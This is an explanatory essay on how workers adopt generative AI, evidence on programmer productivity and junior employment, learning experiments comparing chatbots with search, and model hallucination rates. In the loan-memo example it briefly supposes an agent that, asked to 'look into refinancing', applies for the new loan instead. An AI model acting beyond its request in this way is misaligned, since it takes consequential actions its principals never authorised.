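Most workers either don't use generative AI or use it for a small part of their week. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used it for work in the previous week. Workers used it during 6.3 percent of all working hours. If those users worked average hours, they used it for about 16 percent of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

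The blog says that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but its figures suggest that the increase is small. In summer 2024, 28.2 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week, and at roughly that time it assisted 4.1 percent of all work hours, or about 15 percent of users' hours. The time users say they save has stayed between 5 and 6 percent of their hours. Most of the growth has therefore come from new users. The reported savings also depend on users' guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI.

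Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best recent figure for daily use. In August 2026, 16 percent of American employees used AI at work every day, 32 percent at least a few times a week, and 53 percent at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services, but no more than 17 percent in any other industry. Gallup asks about AI in general, so its figures are not exactly comparable with Bick, Blandin and Deming's.

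Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using generative AI, but only about 15 percent of occupations have more than 70 percent of their workers using it. They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they used AI for. The highest rate of use was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

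Office support staff were among the first to use computers at work, and in 1984 women used them more than men because so many worked as secretaries. Office support staff have been slower to take up AI. Only 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks use it. Clerical workers in general use it less than predictions of what AI can do would suggest, while people with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more than predicted. Bick and colleagues think privacy rules or modest technical skills may hold clerical workers back.

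### Who chooses

A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) compares surveys of firms, workers and executives. According to TechInformed, the surveys showed that in late 2025 about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked for firms that had adopted AI.

These figures can all be right. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine shops with ten employees each do not, 10 percent of firms have adopted it, but 91 percent of workers are at a firm that has. Respondents to the surveys also answered different questions and knew different things, and executives may have wanted to sound modern. If the worker and executive figures are both accurate, at least 37 percent of workers were at firms that had adopted AI but did not use generative AI themselves.

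Some employers require their staff to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Shopify, which made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not take up AI tools. Both are technology companies, and nobody seems to have counted how many employers do the same. Most workers probably face vaguer pressure than a mandate. In the August 2026 Gallup survey, 49 percent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26 percent said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so.

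Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption. At organisations that use AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports it are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. But managers may be keener on AI in teams where it already works well, so this comparison does not measure the effect of their encouragement.

Other workers start using AI without asking anyone. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the head of the online storage company Box, who remembers employees signing up for Box in the early 2010s because they disliked their companies' systems, often without their IT departments knowing for the first couple of years. Levie has an interest in telling this story because he sells software that spread this way, but it resembles that of the managers who bought Apple computers to run VisiCalc. The gap between worker and firm surveys is consistent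 with a lot of hidden AI use, but we can't use it to measure that use because the surveys differ in so many other ways. Workers may also use AI without knowing it when it is built into another program, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

People can use AI and still object to it. Half of the literary translators surveyed in 2023 had used it, for example, and their European federation later campaigned against Amazon's translation service. A survey with only the question "Do you use generative AI for your job?" counts such people as adopters, and its results don't separate willing users from those who use AI because they fear falling behind or losing their jobs.

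### Why someone might use it for only some tasks

Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) show in *The Directions of Technical Change* that partial use of AI can be a stable outcome, though supporters of the argument from precedent usually treat it as a stage on the way to full use. In their mathematical model, a worker uses an AI tool whenever it raises the worker's output. Using the tool takes time, because someone has to instruct it and check what it produces.

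Suppose a consultant spends an hour drafting each report and an hour discussing it with the client, completing four reports in an eight-hour day. An AI tool can write the draft, but instructing the tool and checking its work takes half an hour. Each report now takes an hour and a half, so the consultant completes about 8 / 1.5 = 5.3 a day. The tool is worth using for every draft, but it doesn't shorten the discussions, so the consultant spends a third of the day instructing and checking it and has no reason to spend more.

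In the model's terms, the consultant has passed the "entry" threshold, where using the tool becomes worthwhile, but not the "all-in" threshold, where it would be worth supervising the tool all day. If checking a draft took more than an hour, the consultant would not use the tool at all. A tool can even be better than a worker at a task and still not be worth using. For example, if the consultant already had more drafts than clients had time to discuss, faster drafting would not help.

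The stability lasts only as long as the tool stays the same. In the model, a small improvement near the entry threshold can bring in many new uses, and AI has been improving quickly. Bick and colleagues also found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, which suggests that some of today's shallow use is due to inexperience. Koren and colleagues leave out employers' control over their staff and assume that workers care only about output, so their model does not cover a librarian who refuses AI because of how companies obtained their training data.

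### Use before most of the organised opposition

Much of the opposition to calculators came before they were widely used. Teachers were arguing about them in 1974, when few classrooms had one, and in 1982 most still did not let students use them in mathematics lessons. Opposition to generative AI mostly came after many people had started using it. A third of American workers were using it by summer 2024, about a year before the educators' open letter and the novelists' petition, and almost two years before the writing teachers' resolution.

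There are exceptions on both sides. Los Angeles schools banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and accountants adopted the spreadsheet with no recorded opposition. But the dates make it hard to present today's figures as the final stage of a familiar pattern in which people object to a tool, try it and are reassured. Many of the objectors already knew their colleagues were using AI, and some objected for that reason.

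### More code than finished software

Programmers use generative AI more than workers in almost any other occupation, and their work leaves detailed records. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by pull requests, sets of proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before adding them. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

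Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Little changed on the date of the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then rose further with use. The announcement may still have mattered, because it prompted many people to start using AI.

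AI probably caused only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month, and they attribute an increase of about 46 percent to AI. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. Because the company paid for unlimited AI use, He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper limit than an average.

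The evidence suggests that developers did not game the target, for instance by splitting one change into several pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the additional ones included many new features. But reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not have to reverse more changes, which is reassuring but would not reveal slower kinds of damage. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer a month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

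In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The extra reviewing can fall to people who do not use AI themselves.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked both the code written and the software released by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They matched each new AI user with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 percent more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

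They favour a bottleneck as the explanation. Suppose writing code takes 35 percent of the time needed for a release, and reviewing, testing and other work take 65 percent. If writing becomes 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to 35 / 2.8 + 65 = 77.5 percent of what it was, and output rises by only 29 percent. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only 54 percent. Spreadsheets also made one step much faster and left people to do the rest, though clients then asked for more analysis.

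Demirer and colleagues also looked for extra demand but did not find it. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, strongly in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four app marketplaces they examined. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need time to find them. The data do not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the results may be better.

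An earlier estimate is far smaller. *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in early 2026, estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of American programmers' Python functions and had raised the programmers' output by 3.6 percent. The paper averaged over users and non-users, so it does not contradict Demirer and colleagues' figures for people who adopted every tool.

### Are junior workers the new accounting clerks?

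The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who published a study of records from ADP, an American payroll company, in August 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. A relative fall can include jobs that employers never created. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent, a 13 percent relative decline would mean an actual fall of about 4 percent.

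Other studies found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reported in 2026 that unemployment had not systematically risen among the most exposed American workers, though they saw tentative signs of slower hiring of young people. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) concluded that AI had not affected the youth labor market in Finland. European employers may have been slower to act, or something other than AI may have hurt young Americans.

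All such studies must identify which occupations are exposed to AI, and some do so using AI companies' records of what people ask chatbots. Bick and colleagues think these measures are probably inaccurate, and they list work by Brynjolfsson's team and the Anthropic researchers among the studies that use them. The records seldom show a user's occupation. For example, over 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. Many of those users were probably lawyers or researchers editing their own reports. Random errors in these measures would tend to hide a real effect, while systematic errors could also create a false one.

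Surveys that find low AI use in an occupation do not show that its jobs are safe, because an employer can replace a receptionist with software that the receptionist never used.

Junior workers, like accounting clerks, do much of the routine work. But clerks had an occupation of their own, which shrank while accountancy grew, whereas a junior programmer is training to become a senior one. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may run short of experienced people later. It is also unclear whether AI gives firms a reason to prefer seniors. The *Science* study found that experienced programmers gained most, while He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. The American payroll data are a reason to worry about the youngest workers in jobs exposed to AI, but they cover less than three years of generative AI. The figures for clerks cover about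 35 years and reflect other changes in accounting as well as spreadsheets.

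## Experiments comparing generative AI with search and with unaided work

Experiments, unlike payroll records, can show whether a junior programmer who relies on AI learns less than one who doesn't. Several compare AI with search engines directly by giving some people a language model and others a web search.

### A language model or a web search

In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from chatbots with learning from web search. They published the results in the journal PNAS Nexus in October 2025. Melumad describes the usual design in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. Participants learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot like ChatGPT or the links in a Google search. They could take as long as they liked before writing advice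 on the topic for a friend.

People who had used a language model spent less time learning than people who had used web search, and felt they had learned less. The advice they wrote was shorter, less factual and more generic. In one experiment, 1,501 readers who did not know where the advice came from rated it less helpful and less trustworthy than advice based on web search, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

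To test whether Google had just shown people more varied information, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 participants the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The people who read the summary still wrote thinner advice. The result was similar when everyone used Google but some learned from its AI Overview, a summary written by Google's model. Adding live web links to a chatbot's summaries did not help either, because participants who read a summary had little motivation to open the sources. Library search assistants that cite their sources may have the same weakness.

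The participants had little at stake. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, points out that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice and that the friend they were advising was imaginary. However, later experiments found the same effect with topics that mattered to participants personally. The advice is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since participants who wrote little may have known more but not made the effort to write it down.

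An earlier, much smaller experiment by Stadler and colleagues in 2024 had a similar result. According to a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, 91 German university students spent 20 minutes researching a scientific topic with either Google or ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, then wrote recommendations. The students using ChatGPT expended less mental effort, but their reasoning and arguments were worse. Less effort is not a harm in itself, since calculators save effort too. The poorer reasoning is more worrying, but it comes from one short session with a model that is now several generations old.

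### The MIT essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) also included a group that worked without any tool. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions, 18 with a language model, 18 with a search engine and 18 unaided. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes and interviewed them about their essays. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which people who had used the language model wrote without it and people who had worked unaided wrote with it.

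In the language model group, 83 percent of participants could not quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 11 percent in the other groups. By the researchers' measure, language model users also had the weakest connections between brain regions, and they felt the least ownership of their essays. Kosmyna and colleagues called the long-term harm of such use "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the original study needed about 159 participants, almost three times as many as it had. They also find that the study contradicts itself on the direction of the quoting results from the fourth session. They argue that weaker connections between brain regions might reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thought.

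The quoting test is also a poor measure of learning. A manager who signs a letter that an assistant drafted may be unable to quote it but still understand its subject well. Having participants discuss their arguments in the interviews would have been a better test, but Stanković and colleagues note that the study reports no results from such questions.

The people in the search engine group, who still had to write their own sentences, were as good at quoting their essays as the people who had no tool. Stanković and colleagues use this result against the idea that all outside help builds up cognitive debt. It also counts against treating a chatbot as just another search engine, but it is weak evidence because each group had 18 people.

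### What happens when everyone has the same time

Melumad and Yun's participants could stop whenever they wanted, so people with a chatbot may have learned less partly because they stopped sooner. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) removed most of this difference in study time. In spring 2025, they gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. One group could use AI and had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open on their screens, while the other had Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Both groups used about 33 minutes on average.

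On a test taken immediately afterwards without any tools, students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, an effect size of 0.21. A difference at least that large would arise by chance alone about 7 percent of the time, so the lasting gain is promising but not firmly established. Contractor and Reyes estimate that 17 to 22 percent of the immediate gain came from cheating, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Nobody broke the rules during the second test.

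The result contradicts Melumad and Yun's less directly than it seems to, because students in the AI group could still use the web. The trial therefore tested adding AI to search, not replacing search with it. The AI group also spent a larger share of its time reading and searching than the control group did, and a smaller share writing.

In a Brazilian trial, Barcaui asked 85 business students to prepare a presentation. Those using ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on it, and those using traditional resources reported 5.8. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group understood the material less well. They may have learned less from each hour, or they may have learned less because they studied for fewer hours. Contractor and Reyes's design suits a supervised class, where everyone stays until the end. At work, people who finish a task early usually start another, so the experiments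 that let people stop early are probably the better guide to what office workers will learn.

### Tutors that explain and chatbots that answer

In 2025 Bastani and colleagues published a trial with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye, who practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and others used a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. Walker and colleagues report that the ordinary chatbot improved students' marks in practice but lowered their results in exams without AI by 17 percent compared with students who had never used it. The version that gave hints reduced this harm.

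Critics of the calculator had feared this outcome, and the difference between the two versions suggests that it depends on whether students can get the machine to do the exercise. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including Bastani's, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI. In four of them, learners did better on later tests when the design pushed them to do more of the thinking themselves, with effect sizes between 0.13 and 0.78.

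But withholding answers does not always help. In a 2026 trial by Cao and colleagues, 199 American college students did exercises and received feedback from GPT-5. Those who immediately got the right answer with an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. Teachers wrote the hints in the Turkish trial, whereas GPT-5 wrote its own. Cao's students also got feedback on work they had already done, while a student with an ordinary chatbot can ask for the solution before trying the problem.

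Contractor and Reyes also read their own students' conversations with ChatGPT. Nine percent of those who used it had it do the work for them, and graders rated these students' first essays far above the control group's (effect size 1.5). A week later, writing without AI, they did no better than the control group. Students who had used ChatGPT mainly for explanations kept most of their advantage on the test. The 9 percent were only about six or seven people, and they chose how to use ChatGPT, so they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

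*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, avoids part of this problem by measuring people's ability first. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. This fits the view that easy access to help encourages people to skip practice, although people who were struggling with the puzzles may also have asked for more help.

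### Programmers, lawyers and other working adults

Trials with adults using AI for the kind of work they do are more relevant to the dispute about knowledge work. In 2026 Shen and Tamkin, of Anthropic, had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Developers who had used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it, according to Contractor and Reyes. Those who asked the AI to explain the code it had produced did better than those who just had it write the code or repeatedly fix errors. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

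In a much smaller trial, Gardella and colleagues had 22 novice and intermediate programmers at an American university complete tasks with either GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, or a human partner, and then repeat them alone about a week later. Copilot helped programmers while they had it, but when they worked alone, their performance fell more than that of programmers who had worked with a partner.

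Other workers have learned from AI. Autor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI drafting assistant with patent lawyers. After using it, senior lawyers did better work on their own, but junior lawyers did not. This may be because senior lawyers could judge the drafts and pick up useful ideas from them, while juniors could not yet tell a good draft from a bad one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that customer-support agents had learned from an AI assistant. Cruces and colleagues found that adults with less education kept some of their gains when they later did a task without AI.

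These studies measure whether people learned anything while working with AI. None of them tests whether experienced lawyers or programmers who have used AI for years get worse at work they once did well. That is the kind of deskilling established practitioners have most reason to fear, and the trials with students provide little evidence about it.

### Speed, and what people believe about it

In an early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a small web server, a program that answers requests from browsers, as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot, an AI coding tool, finished 55.8 percent faster than those without it. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Writing a small program from scratch is also an easy task for such a tool.

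In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by about 20 percent.

METR measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025, so it is not a reliable measure of how current tools perform. In company records that run to April 2026, for instance, a 46 percent rise in developers' output is attributed to AI. But METR also found that skilled people could misjudge the effect of a tool they had just used, and that finding may still apply to newer tools.

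Students also misjudge how much AI helps them. At the end of Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had gone without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain measured a week later. Those who had been allowed AI guessed 3 points, which was close. In an English trial with GPT-3.5, pupils aged 14 and 15 thought a chatbot had helped them more than taking notes, but they understood and remembered less of what they had read when they used it. In *Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making*, a trial in occupational medicine, participants made several favourable comments about ChatGPT but none about searching the internet, which they found laborious.

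People's willingness to use AI is weak evidence that it helps them. Supporters of the argument from precedent often treat adoption as a sign that users found a tool worthwhile. That inference is reasonable for the spreadsheet, which did a day's arithmetic in seconds, but less so for a chatbot that people enjoy using and whose effects they can't easily judge.

Teachers have saved time with AI, but their use of it has sometimes harmed their pupils. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 259 science teachers in England, in which ChatGPT cut lesson preparation by 25 minutes a week, or 31 percent, without making the lesson plans worse. In Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues gave some of 193 teachers a GPT-4o assistant for a semester. The teachers mostly used it to generate teaching materials and changed little of what it produced. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, although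 nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had below-average results to begin with.

### Fifty-two papers out of 1,686

Most research on AI in education can't show cause and effect. Walker and colleagues maintain a collection that held 1,686 papers in June 2026, and only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. Of the 868 papers added since the group's previous review, 201 were randomised trials or close substitutes, but only 32 were rigorous enough to qualify. A language model did some of the initial screening, so it may have rejected a few good studies before a person saw them.

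The previous review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found 20 strong papers but no high-quality causal study of students in American schools. The update includes five such studies, though most of the new research still comes from universities.

Walker and colleagues conclude that students tend to learn more from AI that explains new material than from AI that does their work, but that neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reported the review in Education Week under a subheading that called its insights not "clear-cut". These trials from the review show how much the results vary:

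| Students | AI tool | Compared with | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 American undergraduates, mostly in engineering | ChatGPT, for three days | Other resources | Better |
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini in guided lessons, for eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | Better, by 0.26 in effect size |
| 124 people who had studied biology | A chatbot that answered from a textbook | Searching the same textbook | No better |
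| 155 American university students | Feedback on proofs and a mathematics chatbot, for a semester | No AI feedback | No significant difference |
| 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 | An AI tutor added to mathematics software | The software alone | No overall difference |

In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objectives and led class discussions, and pupils used the AI in pairs. This is very different from a student doing homework alone with a chatbot, so the result is better evidence for the teaching method than for the software.

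Voinea and colleagues describe four far more favourable meta-analyses from 2025, which found moderate to large benefits for achievement. But Sawchuk's *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (2026) reports on a new review that found such large-scale syntheses deeply flawed.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis of 12 trials in which language models served as personal learning aids, found an average effect of 0.53 on students' knowledge. The trials differed so much that this average may not help much in predicting the result of a new one, where the likely effect ranged from −0.81 (serious harm) to 1.88 (an enormous benefit). The researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

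### Set beside the calculator trials

The fear that a tool will leave learners without the skill has more experimental support for generative AI than it ever had for calculators. In Ellington's meta-analysis, ordinary classes that had used calculators did about as well as others on paper tests of arithmetic. In several trials of generative AI, Turkish pupils, Brazilian undergraduates and working programmers who had used it did clearly worse than others when tested without it. Other trials have found gains, so the average effect may well be positive. Contractor and Reyes put it at 0.19 across 14 studies other than their own.

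The contrast is partly due to trial design. Most calculator experiments kept the ordinary lessons in written arithmetic, while many AI trials, including the Turkish one, let students have the AI do the whole exercise.

The students at risk may also differ between calculators and AI. Low-ability pupils who used calculators did better on paper tests, while the most able may have lost some skill. Beginners have often done worst with AI. In a German and Dutch trial of GPT-3.5, access to the chatbot had no overall effect on learning to program, but students who knew little beforehand fell further behind. The gains in Sierra Leone were larger for pupils who were already good at mathematics. Exceptions include a five-month Python course in Taiwan, where beginners gained most from an AI system that chose their exercises. Walker and colleagues think there is still too little evidence to say who benefits.

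The AI trials were no longer than the calculator trials. Most lasted from a single session to a semester, and researchers who tested students again usually did so within about a week, though Barcaui waited 45 days.

Some data cover several years, but nobody assigned the people in them to use AI or go without it. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics program used in American schools and colleges, from before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on word problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of getting word problems right fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who used to get 80 percent right (odds of 4 to 1) would then get 75 percent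 right (odds of 3 to 1). This pattern is what one would expect if students had used chatbots to skip practice, though something else may have changed for word problems in those years.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users' skills grew more slowly when their practice records suggested that AI was replacing practice. This pattern did not appear among users who had also qualified for the major international contests. Those contests forbid AI, so people who had let it replace their practice would have been less likely to qualify.

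Most of these results also come from older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which made more mistakes than current ones. Better models should give better explanations, which would help students who ask for them. But they also solve more of the exercises that students are supposed to do themselves, so handing over work could do more harm. A stronger model can easily reverse the result of a speed trial, as may have happened with METR's, but whether it would help or hurt learning is much harder to predict.

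A trial lasting several years would need a comparison group that went without AI the whole time, which would be hard to enforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in the evidence. Controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale, while AI companies have records of enormous numbers of users that don't show what those users can do without AI.

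## How generative AI differs from the earlier tools

A calculator, a spreadsheet, a search engine and a language model can all help with the same office task, but each takes over a different part of it. Which part the tool takes over affects who makes the judgements, where mistakes come from and how people can find them.

### One loan, five tools

Suppose the finance officer of a small company has to decide whether to refinance a loan and write a memo about it for the director. The company owes $400,000 at 8 percent. It pays only the interest each year and must repay the $400,000 in five years. A bank offers to replace the loan with one at 6.5 percent. Switching would cost $15,000: a $5,000 fee to the new bank and a $10,000 charge for ending the old loan early.

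With a calculator, the officer works out that 1.5 percent of $400,000 is $6,000 a year, or $30,000 over five years, so the company gains $15,000 after costs. The calculator only carries out the operations the officer chooses. The likely mistakes are a mistyped number or a forgotten charge. A colleague can catch a mistyped number by repeating the sums, but has to read the old loan's contract to catch a forgotten charge.

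With a spreadsheet, the officer writes the rules once and then changes the figures. If the company sells its building and repays the loan after two years, it saves only $12,000 in interest and loses $3,000 overall by refinancing. The main judgement is therefore how long the company will keep the loan, and the officer, or whoever wrote the template, still makes it. The spreadsheet audits suggest that a wrong formula can go unnoticed for years, but anyone with the file can open the cell and read it.

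The officer uses a search engine to look up other banks' rates. The engine ranks pages written by other people, and the officer decides which to believe. A page may be out of date, or come from a lender that profits when people refinance. The officer can check who published the page and when, and compare it with another.

A language model can write the whole memo from a one-sentence request. It picks the method and the assumptions, for instance that the company will keep the loan for five years, and then makes the recommendation. It can make an error at any of these steps. If the model leaves out the $10,000 charge, refinancing seems to gain $7,000 even when the company sells after two years, and the memo reads just as smoothly. Checking the memo may take the officer nearly as long as writing it, because he or she has to redo the calculation, compare the facts with the contract and judge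 whether the assumptions suit the company.

An agent also fetches the data. It can find the contract in the company's files and collect the banks' offers, so the officer may never see either. It may pick up an offer that the bank has since withdrawn, or misunderstand the request. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. An agent with that fault might respond to "look into refinancing" by applying for the new loan. Checking its work requires all the checks on the memo, plus a record of which files it opened and what it did.

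A contract may mention its early-repayment charge only in a footnote. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported results on long professional documents whose evidence was scattered across text, tables, charts and footnotes. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2 percent of the tasks. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each. A model that met each criterion 92 percent of the time would get all 13 right about a third of the time (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34), so most of what GPT-6 Astra wrote could be correct. But a loan memo that gets only the early-repayment charge wrong can still give the wrong advice.

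### Breadth and repeatability

The most obvious difference is breadth. The University of Leeds' *What do we lose through using Generative AI to write?* notes that a calculator handles a limited set of problems, whereas AI companies advertise their products for any question. The University of Western Australia article points out that in one sitting a chatbot can edit a novel, write an app and draw up a psychological profile of someone the user likes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists a test that covers real tasks from 44 occupations.

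Generative AI's breadth matters most for the argument about jobs. When spreadsheets made arithmetic quick, people still had to set up the problem and discuss the answer, and accountants had more of that work to do. A language model can help with those steps too, so that work may not grow again, or may grow without needing more people. The difference is still one of degree, because spreadsheets also spread well beyond accountancy, and a model that attempts every task does some better than others.

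The Leeds article also contrasts generative AI with calculators. Someone who is good at mathematics gets the same answer by hand as with a calculator, because both follow the same axioms. A loan memo has no single correct version, so a writer and a model won't necessarily produce the same one. A language model also normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same request can produce a different memo, and occasionally a different recommendation.

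But repeatable answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a spreadsheet with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time. If a model recommends refinancing in six of ten attempts, the officer can at least tell that the case is close or that the request was vague. Search results aren't fully repeatable either, because Google adjusts them to the user. An agent can also write a spreadsheet or a short program to do the sums, so that the arithmetic is repeatable and only the choice of method varies.

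Repeatability matters more when somebody has to reconstruct how a piece of work was produced. Ardito, a mathematics lecturer at the University of Manchester, exchanged more than 300 messages with GPT-4 while writing a paper on AI in universities. Nobody could check such a paper by re-entering the original request.

### How often a model guesses

Unlike calculators, language models sometimes guess at answers. Artificial Analysis measures how often they do this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields including law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

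Suppose two models each get 100 questions. The first answers 60 correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is 24/40, or 60 percent. The second answers 40 correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines 57, so its rate is 3/60, or 5 percent. This rate is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is 29 percent for the first model (24 of 84) and 7 percent for the second (3 of 43).

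The real differences in fall 2026 were about as large. The hallucination rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, but 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second among all models for factual accuracy, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a more extreme case. It answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46. It must therefore have got about 22 percent wrong. Dividing that by the 32 percent it didn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 69 percent.

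A model can have a low rate however little it knows, as long as it declines nearly every question it can't answer. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list for September 2026 was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A finance officer who won't check the answers should prefer a model that declines questions it can't answer, but one who checks everything might reasonably prefer a model that knows more.

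These rates do not predict how many false statements a loan memo will contain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models without documents or tools, whereas an officer would normally supply the contract or let the model search.

Models guess partly because of how developers build and grade them. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, shows that the usual first stage of training would produce a model that makes errors even if every text it learned from were true. Common tests then reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns zero, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so declining is better. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers for this reason. The gap between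 4 and 59 percent suggests that developers can reduce guessing, though their models may then give fewer correct answers.

### One voice in place of many authors

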